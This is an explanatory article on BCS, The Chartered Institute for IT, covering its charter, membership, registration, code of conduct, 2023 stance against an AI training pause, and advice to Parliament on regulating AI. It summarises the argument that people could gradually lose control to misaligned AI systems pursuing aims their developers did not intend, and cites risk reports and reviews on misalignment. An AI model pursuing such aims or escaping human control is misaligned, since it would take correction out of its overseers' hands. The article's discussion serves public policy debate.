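# BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, on AI risk and the registration of AI practitioners

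## What BCS is and how it works on AI

BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, is the British professional body for computing. It began in 1957 as the British Computer Society, still its legal name, and has held a Royal Charter since 1984. It is a charity with about 70,000 members. It sets standards for people who work in IT, runs examinations, supports computing teachers and advises government.

In 2023 BCS opposed a pause in training the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and it gathered signatures for its open letter *The future of AI*. The letter denied that AI is an existential threat, meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. BCS has also long argued that the people who build and check AI should join a professional register and be held to a code of conduct. Since June 2026 it has led a government-convened consortium on AI assurance, which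 is the testing of AI systems and of how organisations govern them, to establish whether the systems are safe and work as intended.

### The charter and the members

A Royal Charter is a document by which the monarch creates a corporation and sets its purpose, constitution and powers. According to BCS's account of its own charter, professional institutions and charities can seek one if they show "pre-eminence, stability and permanence" in their field. BCS's charter dates from 31 July 1984. The Charity Commission's *Governing document* entry gives the society's charitable object as promoting the study and practice of computing, and advancing knowledge and education in it, for the benefit of the public. The charter also empowers BCS to set standards of education and experience for the profession and to award chartered status to individuals.

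BCS reads its obligations more broadly than that, describing itself on its page *Our royal charter* as "responsible for ensuring technology shapes a safe and positive future for everyone". But the charitable object gives it no authority over companies or products, and its formal power extends only to people who choose to join.

BCS had 69,691 members at the end of August 2025, about 1,100 fewer than a year earlier, according to its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). The largest group was the 48,016 ordinary professional members, followed by 13,447 students, 3,870 Fellows (the senior grade), 2,663 affiliates and 1,695 associate members. BCS puts the number of people working directly in IT in the UK at well over a million. Its members would make up less than 7% of that workforce even if they all lived and worked in the UK, and not all of them do.

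A Trustee Board runs the charity, and an advisory Council, mostly elected by the members, chooses the charity's senior honorary officers. The Influence Board oversees public policy statements and draws on volunteers with relevant expertise. A BCS statement on AI is therefore the considered view of a committee and its advisers, not necessarily that of most members.

### Membership, registration, chartered status and licensing

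Membership, registration, chartered status and licensing are easily confused. Membership means belonging to BCS. Registration means being listed on a public register of people who have shown competence and accepted a code of conduct, and who can be removed from it. Chartered status is a professional title that a body with a Royal Charter awards after an assessment. Licensing is a legal rule that only registered people may do certain work. BCS can offer the first three to anyone who qualifies, but only the state can introduce licensing.

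*Bye-laws of the British Computer Society* (2014) sets the conditions for joining BCS. A Member, who may use the letters MBCS, needs practical experience with computers and must pass any examinations or other tests of knowledge or experience the Trustee Board sets. A Fellow (FBCS) needs at least five years' responsible experience and an established reputation in computing. Students need only be on a suitable course. The Trustee Board can refuse any applicant. In 2024–25, a surge in applications for Fellowship led BCS to set up a temporary panel to sort them and a working group to find the cause.

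The main chartered title is Chartered IT Professional, or CITP. BCS's *How to become a Chartered IT Professional* sets out five steps, and BCS's *CITP standard* gives the criteria behind them:

1. The applicant joins BCS as a Member or Fellow. (BCS also licenses some other bodies to award the title to their own members.)
2. The applicant submits evidence of skill, using the Skills Framework for the Information Age (SFIA), a catalogue that grades IT skills on seven levels. Four skills must come from the applicant's own field, two of them at level 5 and two at level 3 or above. The applicant must also show level 3 knowledge of five skills outside that field. Accredited qualifications can cover these requirements. Examples from real projects then have to show leadership, decision making, problem solving and attention to ethics, and the applicant lists recent and planned training.
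3. A supporter who knows the applicant's work, such as a manager, colleague or client, vouches for the application.
4. An assessor reviews it, and in some cases a review panel does so too.
5. BCS gives its decision. Successful applicants may put CITP after their names, and the others receive feedback for another attempt.

In early 2025 the application cost £160 and the title £46 a year, according to BCS's *Chartered IT Professional (CITP)* page. Holders must later revalidate to show that their knowledge is current.

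The CITP title is a limited guide to competence in AI. AI is not among the six specialisms that BCS recognises within CITP, which include cyber security, data and analytics, and architecture. A machine learning engineer can qualify by the general route or perhaps under data and analytics, but an employer can't tell for certain from the title whether the holder can test an AI model for dangerous behaviour. The ethical issues that applicants must cover are sustainability, equality and inclusion, and legal, social or professional matters. These could include harm from AI, but an applicant can meet the requirement without mentioning it. Holders can also choose whether to appear on the public register, so someone who is not listed may still hold the title.

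CITP is one of several registers open to BCS members. A more junior register is for Registered IT Technicians, and BCS can also register suitable members as engineers, under licence from the Engineering Council, or as specialists in health and care informatics. In its *Guidance for assessors*, BCS calls itself "the regulator for the Chartered IT Professional standard", but it regulates only the title and doesn't control who may do the work.

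People in the UK don't need qualifications, BCS membership or a place on any of these registers to write software or to build, sell or inspect an AI system. When BCS asks the government to require AI practitioners to register, it is asking for a change in the law.

In medicine, by contrast, the Medical Act 1983 requires physicians and surgeons in public hospitals to be on the General Medical Council's register and hold a licence to practise. Medical certificates that the law requires are invalid unless the person signing them is registered and licensed, and falsely claiming to be a registered doctor is a crime. A doctor whom the Council strikes off loses their career as well as their title, while a software engineer whom BCS expels can keep working in the same job.

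### The code of conduct and its enforcement

Every member accepts a code of conduct, whatever their grade, job or country. The version that BCS (2022) adopted in June of that year groups the rules under four duties:

- Public interest: members must have due regard for public health, privacy, security, the wellbeing of others and the environment, and must not discriminate.
- Professional competence and integrity: they must take on only work that they are competent to do, keep their knowledge up to date, obey the law and refuse bribes.
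- Duty to the "relevant authority", which usually means the employer or client: they must work with care, avoid conflicts of interest, keep confidences, and neither misrepresent nor withhold information about how a product performs.
- Duty to the profession: they must uphold its reputation and that of BCS, and help other members to develop.

The code does not mention AI, but several of its rules would apply to people who build it. An engineer who knew that a model had failed its safety tests could not honestly describe it to a customer as safe. The person in charge of a project that is the first of its kind should use peer review where appropriate. Members must support a colleague who in good faith raises a concern about danger or wrongdoing, and those in senior posts should try to ensure that nobody suffers for doing so.

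Other provisions limit its scope. The code "governs the conduct of the individual, not the nature of the business", so a member can work for a company whose whole product line other members think reckless without breaching it. The rule against withholding information does not apply where the member has a lawful duty of confidentiality. If an employer's instructions conflict with a member's professional judgement, the guidance tells the member to point out the likely risks and consequences. It does not tell the member to refuse the work or to warn anyone outside the organisation. An engineer who objected in writing to an unsafe release, was overruled and then helped to ship it might well have met that part of the guidance, although the duty to the public could still count against them. BCS's disciplinary committees would decide how to weigh the two.

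Anyone can complain by emailing the details to BCS, according to BCS's *Dealing with a breach of the code*. A member who learns that another member has broken the code must tell BCS at once. Under the 2014 bye-laws, a committee of the Trustee Board then investigates, hears the case and can impose penalties, and the accused member can appeal.

Expulsion is the heaviest penalty. It requires either a two-thirds vote of the trustees present at a properly constituted meeting or a decision by a committee with authority from the Board. The member must first have at least 21 days' written notice of the grounds and a chance to be heard, and may bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. Once an investigation has begun, the BCS bye-laws keep the person in membership until it finishes, even if they resign. These procedures are serious and close in form to those of a statutory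 regulator, but the penalty is weaker because an expelled member loses the letters and standing that go with BCS and remains free to practise.

### The parts of BCS that deal with AI

BCS's connection with AI predates its current AI group. According to a short history by Eduardo Alonso, the researcher Max Clowes wrote to BCS in October 1964, after a one-day symposium, asking to form a study group on the subject. A separate learned society, the AISB (Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour), grew out of that group. The current Specialist Group on Artificial Intelligence (SGAI) dates from 1980. According to the summary on EurAI's *British Computer Society Specialist Group on Artificial Intelligence (BCS-SGAI)* page, its mission is to foster achievement, capability and awareness in AI in both business and research, and to promote the interests of people who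 work in the field.

SGAI is a volunteer community, and its main event is a research conference held each December at Peterhouse, a Cambridge college. The forty-fifth was in 2025, and the group has announced the forty-sixth. Expert referees review the papers, and the academic publisher Springer publishes the proceedings. The 2025 papers came from authors in 22 countries. The group also runs a forum for research students, online seminars and a yearly event on practical uses of AI in business. It had 1,869 members in November 2025, according to the chair's report in BCS SGAI's *Annual General Meeting* (2025). That is under three per cent of BCS's total membership.

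Max Bramer, emeritus professor of information technology at the University of Portsmouth, chairs the group. He also chaired the 2025 conference and signed the 2023 open letter as the group's head.

The programme mostly covers techniques and applications. The 2025 workshops were on generative AI, law and ethics, safer AI for health and care, business and finance, and methods for explaining what AI systems do. The technical keynotes that BCS SGAI lists since 2003 include talks on computer models of evolution, the semantic web and AI in health care. The title of one 2015 keynote, "Artificial Intelligence: Evil? or Just Not Happening?", comes close to the dispute over extreme risk. SGAI gives BCS links to academic AI research, especially in Britain. On this evidence, though, SGAI has not been a centre for research on whether very capable systems could escape human control, so its expertise is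 less directly relevant to the open letter's claim than its name might suggest.

The Fellows Technical Advisory Group (F-TAG) draws on Fellows, the senior grade of members, for technical advice. It wrote the paper in which BCS argued against a pause in 2023. F-TAG reports to the Community Board, which looks after membership, and is separate from both SGAI and the Influence Board. Fellowship is based on experience and reputation in computing generally, so a Fellow may be an authority on databases or hospital systems and have no particular background in AI.

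BCS also examines people in AI through its Foundation Certificate in Artificial Intelligence, which it has recommended to AI and machine learning engineers as a first step. The certificate does not put its holder on a register. It is also not on the list of qualifications that BCS accredits towards CITP, although an applicant could offer it as part of their evidence. The qualification on that list closest to AI is a master's-level apprenticeship for AI data specialists, which counts partly towards CITP.

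### Income and leadership

In the year to August 2025, BCS earned £12.2 million of its £21.9 million income from qualifications and examinations, and £6.9 million from membership. Examination income had fallen from £15.6 million the year before, mostly because of a drop in apprenticeship assessments, and BCS ended the year with a deficit of £2.2 million and about 40 redundancies. After their shares of costs, membership made a surplus of £2.0 million and examinations lost £1.1 million. The trustees aim for a large increase in members by 2030, and they list failing to keep BCS's products and public positions up to date with AI among the major risks.

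BCS therefore has a financial interest in the policy it recommends. A law requiring AI practitioners to register would probably send many of them to BCS, which would collect application fees, subscriptions and examination income. Most professional bodies that ask for registration have a similar interest. This is a reason to want evidence from other sources on how much good registration would do, though it is not evidence against registration.

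Two chief executives have spoken for BCS during most of the debate on AI. Rashik Parmar became chief executive on 1 October 2022 after four decades at IBM, where he had been vice-president for technology in Europe, according to the Engineering Council's *Rashik Parmar becomes new Chief Executive Officer of BCS* (2022). He left at the end of 2024. Rob Deri filled in for six months, and Sharron Gunn succeeded him on 1 July 2025. Gunn had been chief operating officer of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, and accountancy has a much longer history of chartered status than IT.

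## The 2023 case against a pause and the "force for good" letter

BCS joined the public argument over AI risk in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. That March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, had published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

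### The paper against a pause

BCS replied with *Helping AI grow up without pressing pause*, a paper by F-TAG, its technical advisory group of Fellows. Adam Leon Smith, who chaired the group, edited the paper with the lawyer Sam De Silva. F-TAG had just over 20 members, with expertise "from software testing to Smart Homes". A member of BCS's AI specialist group also contributed to the paper.

The group argued that a pause would not work because companies and governments would ignore it, that it would delay research on problems such as climate change and the diagnosis of disease, and that it would give an advantage to "bad actors" who carried on. At a BCS panel that Claire Penketh reported on, Smith called the first argument the main one: "we didn't believe anyone would stop".

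The argument about delay depends on a misreading. F-TAG described FLI as proposing to pause "all AI research and development", but the pause letter includes the sentence "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated the point on 31 March, more than a month before the BCS paper came out. Under the proposal, systems already on sale could stay in use, and only the few companies able to train a model larger than GPT-4 would have to stop anything.

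Most of the research F-TAG wanted to protect would therefore have continued. The group wrote that most AI work having an impact was "specific AI, which is narrow in its application", and its examples included a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A pause in training bigger chatbots would not have affected that program. There would still have been some loss, because general models have since become useful in science and a six-month pause might have delayed those benefits, but it would have been much smaller than the loss BCS described.

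The doubt about compliance is stronger. FLI wanted a "public and verifiable" pause that covered all the key actors, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree one quickly. It suggested defining the limit by the amount of computation used in training, a rough measure of a model's power. Training on that scale takes many specialised chips, so few organisations would have needed watching. BCS itself told Parliament that September that only the best-resourced organisations could work at the frontier.

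However, FLI did not explain who would inspect the data centres or what would happen if a major government refused to take part. A moratorium in one country would not bind companies in another. Elon Musk, the pause letter's most famous signatory, had launched his own AI company by July 2023, which also supports BCS's position.

F-TAG named companies, researchers, organised crime groups and "entire nations" as bad actors that might defy a pause. Criminals are the weakest example, because a gang that could not afford to train a model beyond GPT-4 would gain nothing from a ban on training one. Rival states and large companies are a more serious worry. FLI replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but it gave no evidence, and its argument would not apply to a pause that governments later extended.

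F-TAG also played down the technology, arguing that LLMs learn relationships between words, not between meanings, and that ChatGPT was "a distraction" from making AI systems reason better. It cited in support an article co-written by the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter. Marcus doubted that LLMs understand anything but still wanted companies to stop scaling them up.

In place of a pause, BCS proposed these measures:

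- independent audits of AI developers' processes and systems
- health warnings, labels and a chance for people to give informed consent
- professional registration for the people who develop AI
- better computing education for children and adults
- regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision before wider release.

FLI wanted some of the same measures. In its letter, it called for "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem", new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm. The two organisations differed mainly over whether training should wait until such checks existed.

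F-TAG acknowledged that, in May 2023, nobody was accredited to certify AI systems, firms selling "audit-like services" were as unregulated as AI developers, and the necessary technical standards were at least 12 to 18 months away. A six-month pause would have ended well before then. For sandboxes, the group cited a finding that they bring products to market 40% faster, which does not show that they make products safer. It also noted that audits, sandboxes and monitored use all require the organisation deploying a system to state its intended use. This suits a hospital buying diagnostic software, but is less help with a general model whose dangerous abilities might come to light only after training, in uses nobody had planned.

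### The "force for good" letter

On 7 June BCS invited signatures for its own open letter to the UK government and industry. It publicised the letter in July, reporting more than 1,370 signatures. The letter is three sentences long. In the first, the signatories declare that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and that it will be a "transformative force for good" if people make the right critical decisions about its development and use. In the other two, they call for professional standards, a code of conduct, international collaboration and properly funded regulation, so that "Coded in Britain" becomes a mark of quality.

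The letter's opening sentence flatly denies that AI threatens humanity's survival, then promises benefits if people make the right decisions. Taken literally, it applies that condition only to the promise, so bad decisions might deprive humanity of the benefits or cause lesser harms, but could never endanger its survival. The signatories gave no argument, time limit or probability for that claim. A more generous reading is that AI will not threaten humanity provided people govern it well. Many of those who worry about extinction would agree with this version, since they think the danger depends on governance and are asking for it to improve.

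People signed the letter for different reasons. In the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*, Richard Carter, the founder of a cybersecurity business, called an existential threat "too far-fetched". Hema Purohit, who leads on digital health for BCS, said that one motive for signing was the need for rules on testing and governance. BCS's invitation encouraged this range of reasons. BCS explains on its *Sign our open letter on the future of AI* page that signing means agreeing that the UK can help lead on international standards. The explanation does not mention existential risk, although the letter's text appears just below it. BCS had planned to close the letter on 30 July 2023, but was still inviting signatures in June 2026.

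The count therefore shows that BCS could find well over a thousand people willing to endorse the text, including respected academics such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning at Edinburgh. But the count is not evidence of what computing professionals in general believed, because people chose whether to sign, nobody could register disagreement, and BCS published only a selection of the names. Even if every signatory had been a member, they would have made up less than 2% of the membership. The pause letter had about twenty times as many signatures, but its count was no better as an opinion poll, and FLI admitted that some people had maliciously added false names.

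Rashik Parmar, then chief executive of BCS, said the letter showed that "the tech community" did not believe in "the nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". Taylor (2023) reported in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* that most of the signatories were in the UK, and the BBC noted that none of them ran a major AI company.

### The case for taking extinction seriously

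Eight days before BCS opened its letter, some of the most prominent people in "the tech community" had taken the opposite view. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and by the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisation said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had confirmed each signatory by email or in person, and that no leaders from Meta had signed.

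Like the BCS list, this one is not a random sample, and some of its signatories had commercial interests. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee later heard concerns that large AI companies could use talk of extreme risk to obtain rules that shut out competitors. That concern applies less easily to university researchers such as Hinton and Bengio. F-TAG cited no survey for its claim that "most experts" were not concerned about AI being too powerful, and this list contradicts it.

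The argument behind the statement is roughly as follows. Several companies are openly trying to build systems that match or surpass people at almost every task, and no known law of nature rules this out. Their developers cannot reliably predict or control what such systems do. Companies and governments would still have strong reasons to hand important work to them, because those that held back would fall behind. People could then gradually lose control to systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, without anyone deciding to give it up. Nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, so people have to take precautions before the danger is proven.

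This argument requires only that the chance of extinction is large enough to be worth reducing, not that extinction is likely, so an opponent has to show that the chance is negligible. Parmar came closest to doing so at the BCS panel, where he said there would always be a person who "switches off the computer". That assumes the person would notice the problem in time and still be able and willing to act. Hadrien Pouget, an AI policy analyst on the same panel, worried that people would come to trust these systems too quickly and oversee them less.

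The stronger reply is that the scenario is speculative. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took this view in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), after hearing 41 expert witnesses. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, told the committee he saw no strong existential risk from LLMs. Stuart Russell said LLMs were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle", and he could not say with any certainty that the missing pieces would take more than 20 years to find. The committee called concerns about existential risk exaggerated. It judged that such risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten.

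Other respected bodies therefore shared BCS's wish to turn attention away from existential risk. The Royal Society (2023) also warned that hype about it could distract from privacy, bias and misinformation. But the BCS letter went further than the committee or the Royal Society by flatly denying the risk. The committee put the likelihood above zero and wanted the government to keep watching, and the Royal Society joined three other national academies in calling for action on both immediate harms and existential risk, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

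FLI has since hardened its demands, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people have signed the call, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

### Parmar's statements and the member survey

In his public comments in 2023, Parmar sometimes denied the danger and sometimes ranked it below others. In June, as BCS recorded in a review of its media work, he said that many fears about AI came from films and books such as *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. Fiction may explain some public anxiety, but this argument does not rebut Hinton or Bengio, whose concerns came from decades of work on the technology. An idea can also appear in a film and still be correct. Parmar also said that people should have "a healthy scepticism" about how big technology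 companies use AI.

Parmar's wording was more careful by November, when the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and the governments there signed a declaration on AI safety. He welcomed the declaration's attention to present problems, especially disinformation in elections, which BCS considered "more pressing than speculation about existential risk", according to Business Biscuit's *Swindon-based BCS responds to signing of historic Bletchley Declaration on AI*. Someone could accept this claim about priorities and still believe that the existential risk is real.

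Before the summit BCS also surveyed its members. It sent an online questionnaire to all its UK members and received 1,304 replies between 10 and 29 August, according to BCS's *PM should make ethics a priority at AI Safety Summit* (2023). The main results were:

- 88% thought it important for the UK to take a lead on global ethical standards in AI and other high-stakes technologies.
- 82% thought organisations should have to publish their policies on the ethical use of such technologies.
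- 81% thought it important for technologists to demonstrate their ethical credentials through recognised professional standards.
- 24% chose health and care as the first priority for ethical AI standards, ahead of defence at 16%.

These answers come from a minority of members who chose to reply, and probably over-represent people interested in ethics. The questions were also easy to agree with. One was about how important it was for the government to take a lead in shaping ethical standards, with no mention of any drawback or competing aim.

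The fuller account, BCS's *Living with AI and emerging technologies*, gives figures on members' own experience. In the previous year, 19% had faced an ethical challenge at work, 69% had not and 12% were unsure. BCS concluded that about a third had faced one, which is true only if all the unsure respondents are included. Among those who described their employer's response, 41% had received no support. Of those without support, 13% had been threatened with dismissal, faced disciplinary action or left their jobs.

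BCS reported no question about existential risk, so the survey can't show whether members agreed with the open letter issued two months earlier. The survey also had little visible effect on the summit's agenda. A government spokesperson replied that the summit would focus on frontier AI, the most advanced systems, because the risks there were "most novel and urgent" (Landi, 2023, *IT professionals urge Rishi Sunak to make AI ethics a priority*).

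### The forecasts, three years on

In September 2023 BCS gave written evidence to the Lords committee's inquiry into LLMs. The inquiry had asked how the technology would develop over the next three years, a period that ended in September 2026. *Capabilities and Trends of Large Language Models* (Nyamande, 2023) set out the BCS answer, drawing on four expert contributors and reusing several passages from the F-TAG paper.

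BCS got a good deal right. It expected LLMs to work with images and sound as well as text and to connect with other software, and both have happened. It warned that LLMs would keep producing false statements and that people would believe them too readily. It also described a divide between "GPU-rich" and "GPU-poor" organisations (GPUs are the specialised chips used to train AI), and a small number of very well-funded companies still build the most capable models. Compact models that run on personal devices have spread, as BCS predicted.

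BCS was wrong in its central forecast. It expected "incremental changes", with an occasional leap, and suggested that many specialised models might replace a single generalist. It said that the LLMs of the time would struggle to diagnose specific medical conditions or do "non-trivial arithmetic". It also repeated F-TAG's view that these models were not a significant improvement in reasoning and were a distraction from achieving one.

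By 2026 general-purpose LLMs were solving research problems. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents unpublished problems in theoretical physics, along with the tools a working physicist would have, and graded the final answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 out of 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. On 8 September 2026, just as the forecast period was ending, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI had fully formulated its results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

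Other tests show where models still fail. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on two kinds of physics problem. The models completely solved between 49% and 68% of the problems that involved deriving published results. Without tools, they completely solved between 19% and 74% of the problems that changed the theoretical conditions and asked what followed. Tools helped four of the models complete more of these, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. Flawed marking may make some benchmark scores too low. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had experts re-grade answers and found leading physics benchmarks close to saturation, the point at which models score so highly that a test can no longer separate them.

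In BCS's defence, its remarks about reasoning described the models of 2023, which did make elementary mistakes. It was also right that combining LLMs with other technologies would matter. Agents now write and run code, and OpenAI used Lean, which checks proofs by explicit logical rules, for its Navier–Stokes result. But LLMs were not a distraction from better reasoning, because the systems that now reason well are built on them.

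Better forecasts were available at the time. The Royal Statistical Society (2023) told the same inquiry to expect larger models, which would probably perform better. The committee concluded that models would become bigger and more capable, and that sudden leaps in ability were possible within three years.

F-TAG also made one longer-term forecast, calling it "somewhat misleading" to suggest that "too powerful" AI would emerge within six months or even six years. The six years run until May 2029, and F-TAG did not define "too powerful", so nobody can clearly judge whether the forecast is right. It rested mainly on LLMs' weak reasoning and on doubt that rapid progress would continue, and neither reason still holds.

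These gains in ability don't prove that the BCS letter was wrong about extinction. For AI to destroy humanity, a system would have to be capable of it and act in ways that led to it, and people would have to fail to stop it in time. Physics and mathematics tests measure only capability. The best public evidence on the other two conditions comes from developers' safety reports and outside reviews of them. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three routes to catastrophe covered in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and help with chemical or biological weapons.

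METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the current risk of catastrophe low. It reached that view mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's review supports BCS on the danger from today's systems, but gives little support to a denial with no time limit. If limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, progress of the kind BCS failed to foresee will raise it unless the safeguards improve too.

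## Advice to Parliament and government on regulating AI

BCS had been advising Parliament and the government on AI for more than five years before the pause debate. Most of its advice concerned everyday uses of AI, such as software that rates employees or helps doctors read scans. BCS wanted existing regulators to supervise those uses, with strict conditions on systems that help make decisions about people.

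### The Lords inquiry and the National AI Strategy

In June 2017 the House of Lords set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Its *Call for evidence* (2017) included the question of whether and how the state should regulate AI. Witnesses had until 6 September to submit up to six pages. BCS sent written evidence but did not appear before the committee.

The committee published its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), the following April. Some witnesses had told it that existing law was enough, some wanted immediate action and others preferred to proceed in stages, but few could name specific rules. The committee judged that blanket AI-specific regulation would be "inappropriate" at that stage, and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. It also proposed a code of ethics that organisations could sign up to, which might later form the basis for legislation.

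BCS later took a similar position on regulation, but there is little sign that it shaped the committee's position. In its discussion of regulation, the committee cited many witnesses but not BCS. They included Alan Bundy, who later signed the BCS letter. He and several colleagues argued that existing product and liability law already covered most AI. The committee also drew on the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC), an expert panel of BCS and two other bodies, for a point about start-ups' difficulty in obtaining data. UKCRC had sent its own *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*.

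In August 2021, a month before the government published its National AI Strategy, BCS issued a report on what the priorities should be. Its main message, according to BCS's *Policy consultations and research* page, was that the UK could lead the world in ethical AI if more people from diverse and non-technical backgrounds entered the field. National Technology News reported in *UK could lead on ethical AI, say industry experts* that BCS had also found "wide variation" in competence and ethical practice among organisations using AI. In the strategy, the government promised to consult on regulating some uses of AI.

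### The 2022 proposals and the 2023 white paper

In July 2022, the government proposed that existing regulators apply a common set of principles to AI, each within its own field. These regulators included the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection, and Ofcom, which oversees communications. BCS replied that September in *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). It broadly welcomed the plan and supported a "light-touch, risk and context-based approach", on the grounds that AI was still emerging and changing quickly.

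Under this approach, organisations would be as free as possible to innovate, provided they could show that they were ethical, competent and accountable. Regulators would concentrate on uses with clear evidence of real risk, though they could be more cautious about untried ones. The rules would also depend on context, so image-recognition software might face few checks when sorting holiday photos and many when looking for tumours.

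BCS doubted whether regulators and organisations could cope with the new duties, which would add to regulators' work when Ofcom was also facing the Online Safety Bill. Where several regulators covered the same system, they might interpret a principle such as fairness differently. Smaller organisations might avoid AI, as many had responded to data protection law by keeping as little data as possible.

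BCS illustrated the problem with an imagined logistics company whose human resources department uses AI to judge staff performance. An understaffed IT department must ensure that the system complies with the law, but it lacks data science expertise, influence over the managers involved and access to the board, so the company fails to comply. The regulator then helps the company to appoint a technology chief who reports to the board, and staff in both departments join professional registers. This is a convincing account of how compliance goes wrong inside a company. However, the solution requires a regulator that has time to help a single firm, and BCS itself doubted that regulators would have it.

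In a white paper in March 2023, the government kept to its plan but proposed central support to help regulators coordinate. This partly met BCS's concern about overlap, although BCS was one of many bodies that had responded. BCS held a roundtable on the white paper in June. In July it worked with the National Engineering Policy Centre, on behalf of the government's Office for AI, to ask engineers how the principles of safety and risk would work in practice and what needed to change.

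### The evidence to the Commons inquiry

BCS gave more detailed advice to the Commons Science and Technology Committee, which was examining how the UK governs AI. Its submission (BCS, 2022) is dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. BCS reused much of its September response and added two surveys to support its claim that standards of AI governance were uneven.

In 2018 more than 4,400 BCS members rated the general standard of ethical practice at the organisations where they worked. Of these, 24% called it quite low or very low, 32% called it quite high or very high, and 36% chose neither. The question covered all information technology, but BCS applied the result to AI because organisations often govern AI through the same structures as their other digital systems. That inference is reasonable but indirect, and the survey was four years old when BCS made it.

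For the other survey, BCS commissioned YouGov to ask a representative sample of 2,076 UK adults in 2020 which organisations they trusted "to use algorithms to make decisions about you personally". Of those surveyed, 53% said none and 16% did not know. Health and social care was trusted most, by 17%, while 10% trusted the government. The sample makes this good evidence of public unease, but the question gave no example of a decision and did not mention any human check. BCS published the results that September, weeks after an outcry over the algorithm used to grade cancelled school exams, which may have lowered trust.

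BCS wanted organisations that use AI to keep data in standard formats that auditors and regulators can process and, where necessary, to record a system's outputs so that others can check them for bias. It said they should allow for real-world data with missing or invalid entries. They should also identify "reasonably foreseeable exceptional circumstances" and show that, in those circumstances, the system would stay technically sound and people would use it ethically.

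Suppose a welfare department uses an AI system, trained on claims from ordinary years, to score benefit claims for fraud. A flood then closes hundreds of businesses, and thousands of people claim for the first time, many without their documents. The system might rate them as suspicious because they look unlike earlier honest claimants. The department can foresee that a flood will happen at some point, so BCS's condition would oblige it to test for this in advance and to have a plan, such as setting the scores aside when the number of flagged claims jumps.

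### "Problematic" systems

BCS also gave five marks of what it called a "problematic" AI system. The fraud system has all of them:

1. **It must process streams of data in real time.** Claims arrive all day, and the system scores each one at once.
2. **It uses "probabilistic self-learning algorithms" to inform decisions with significant consequences for people.** The system adjusts itself as investigators confirm or reject its suspicions, and a high score can delay money that a family needs for rent.
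3. **People find it difficult to uncover how it reaches decisions.** An officer sees a score of 87 out of 100 but cannot tell which details of the claim produced it.
4. **The "contestability of a decision is not deterministic".** This seems to mean that no fixed rule settles a challenge. A claimant cannot disprove a probability, and two officers might decide the same appeal differently.
5. **The decision ultimately depends on judgement and an understanding of the broader context.** Six claims from one address could come from a fraudster or from the residents of a hostel.

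BCS told the committee that the overriding aim should be to stop such systems from making decisions about people "in the first place". BCS had said in its September response that they should fall below the threshold for regulatory approval unless their design changed significantly. This is much stricter than "light-touch" suggests, but BCS did not explain who would stop them. Many medical devices need approval before sale, but a government department or an employer can start using most other software without asking a regulator.

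The test is also easy to evade because, as BCS worded it, a system is problematic only if it has all five marks. The welfare department could avoid the label by scoring the day's claims together overnight, or by preventing the system from learning after release, and claimants would be no better off. A test that started from the consequences for people and treated the other marks as reasons for extra caution would be harder to evade.

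### The right to human review

BCS argued that human review of AI decisions "needs legal protection". At the time, the main protection was Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covered fully automated decisions about people. BCS wanted the government to clarify whether the article banned such decisions or only gave people a right to challenge them.

It also pointed out that the right to human review, as part of data protection law, did not apply to decisions that used no personal data, however serious their effects. A health authority might, for instance, let an algorithm choose which clinics to close by comparing building costs and total patient numbers. Patients could lose nearby care, but Article 22 would not help them because the algorithm had not processed any information about them as individuals.

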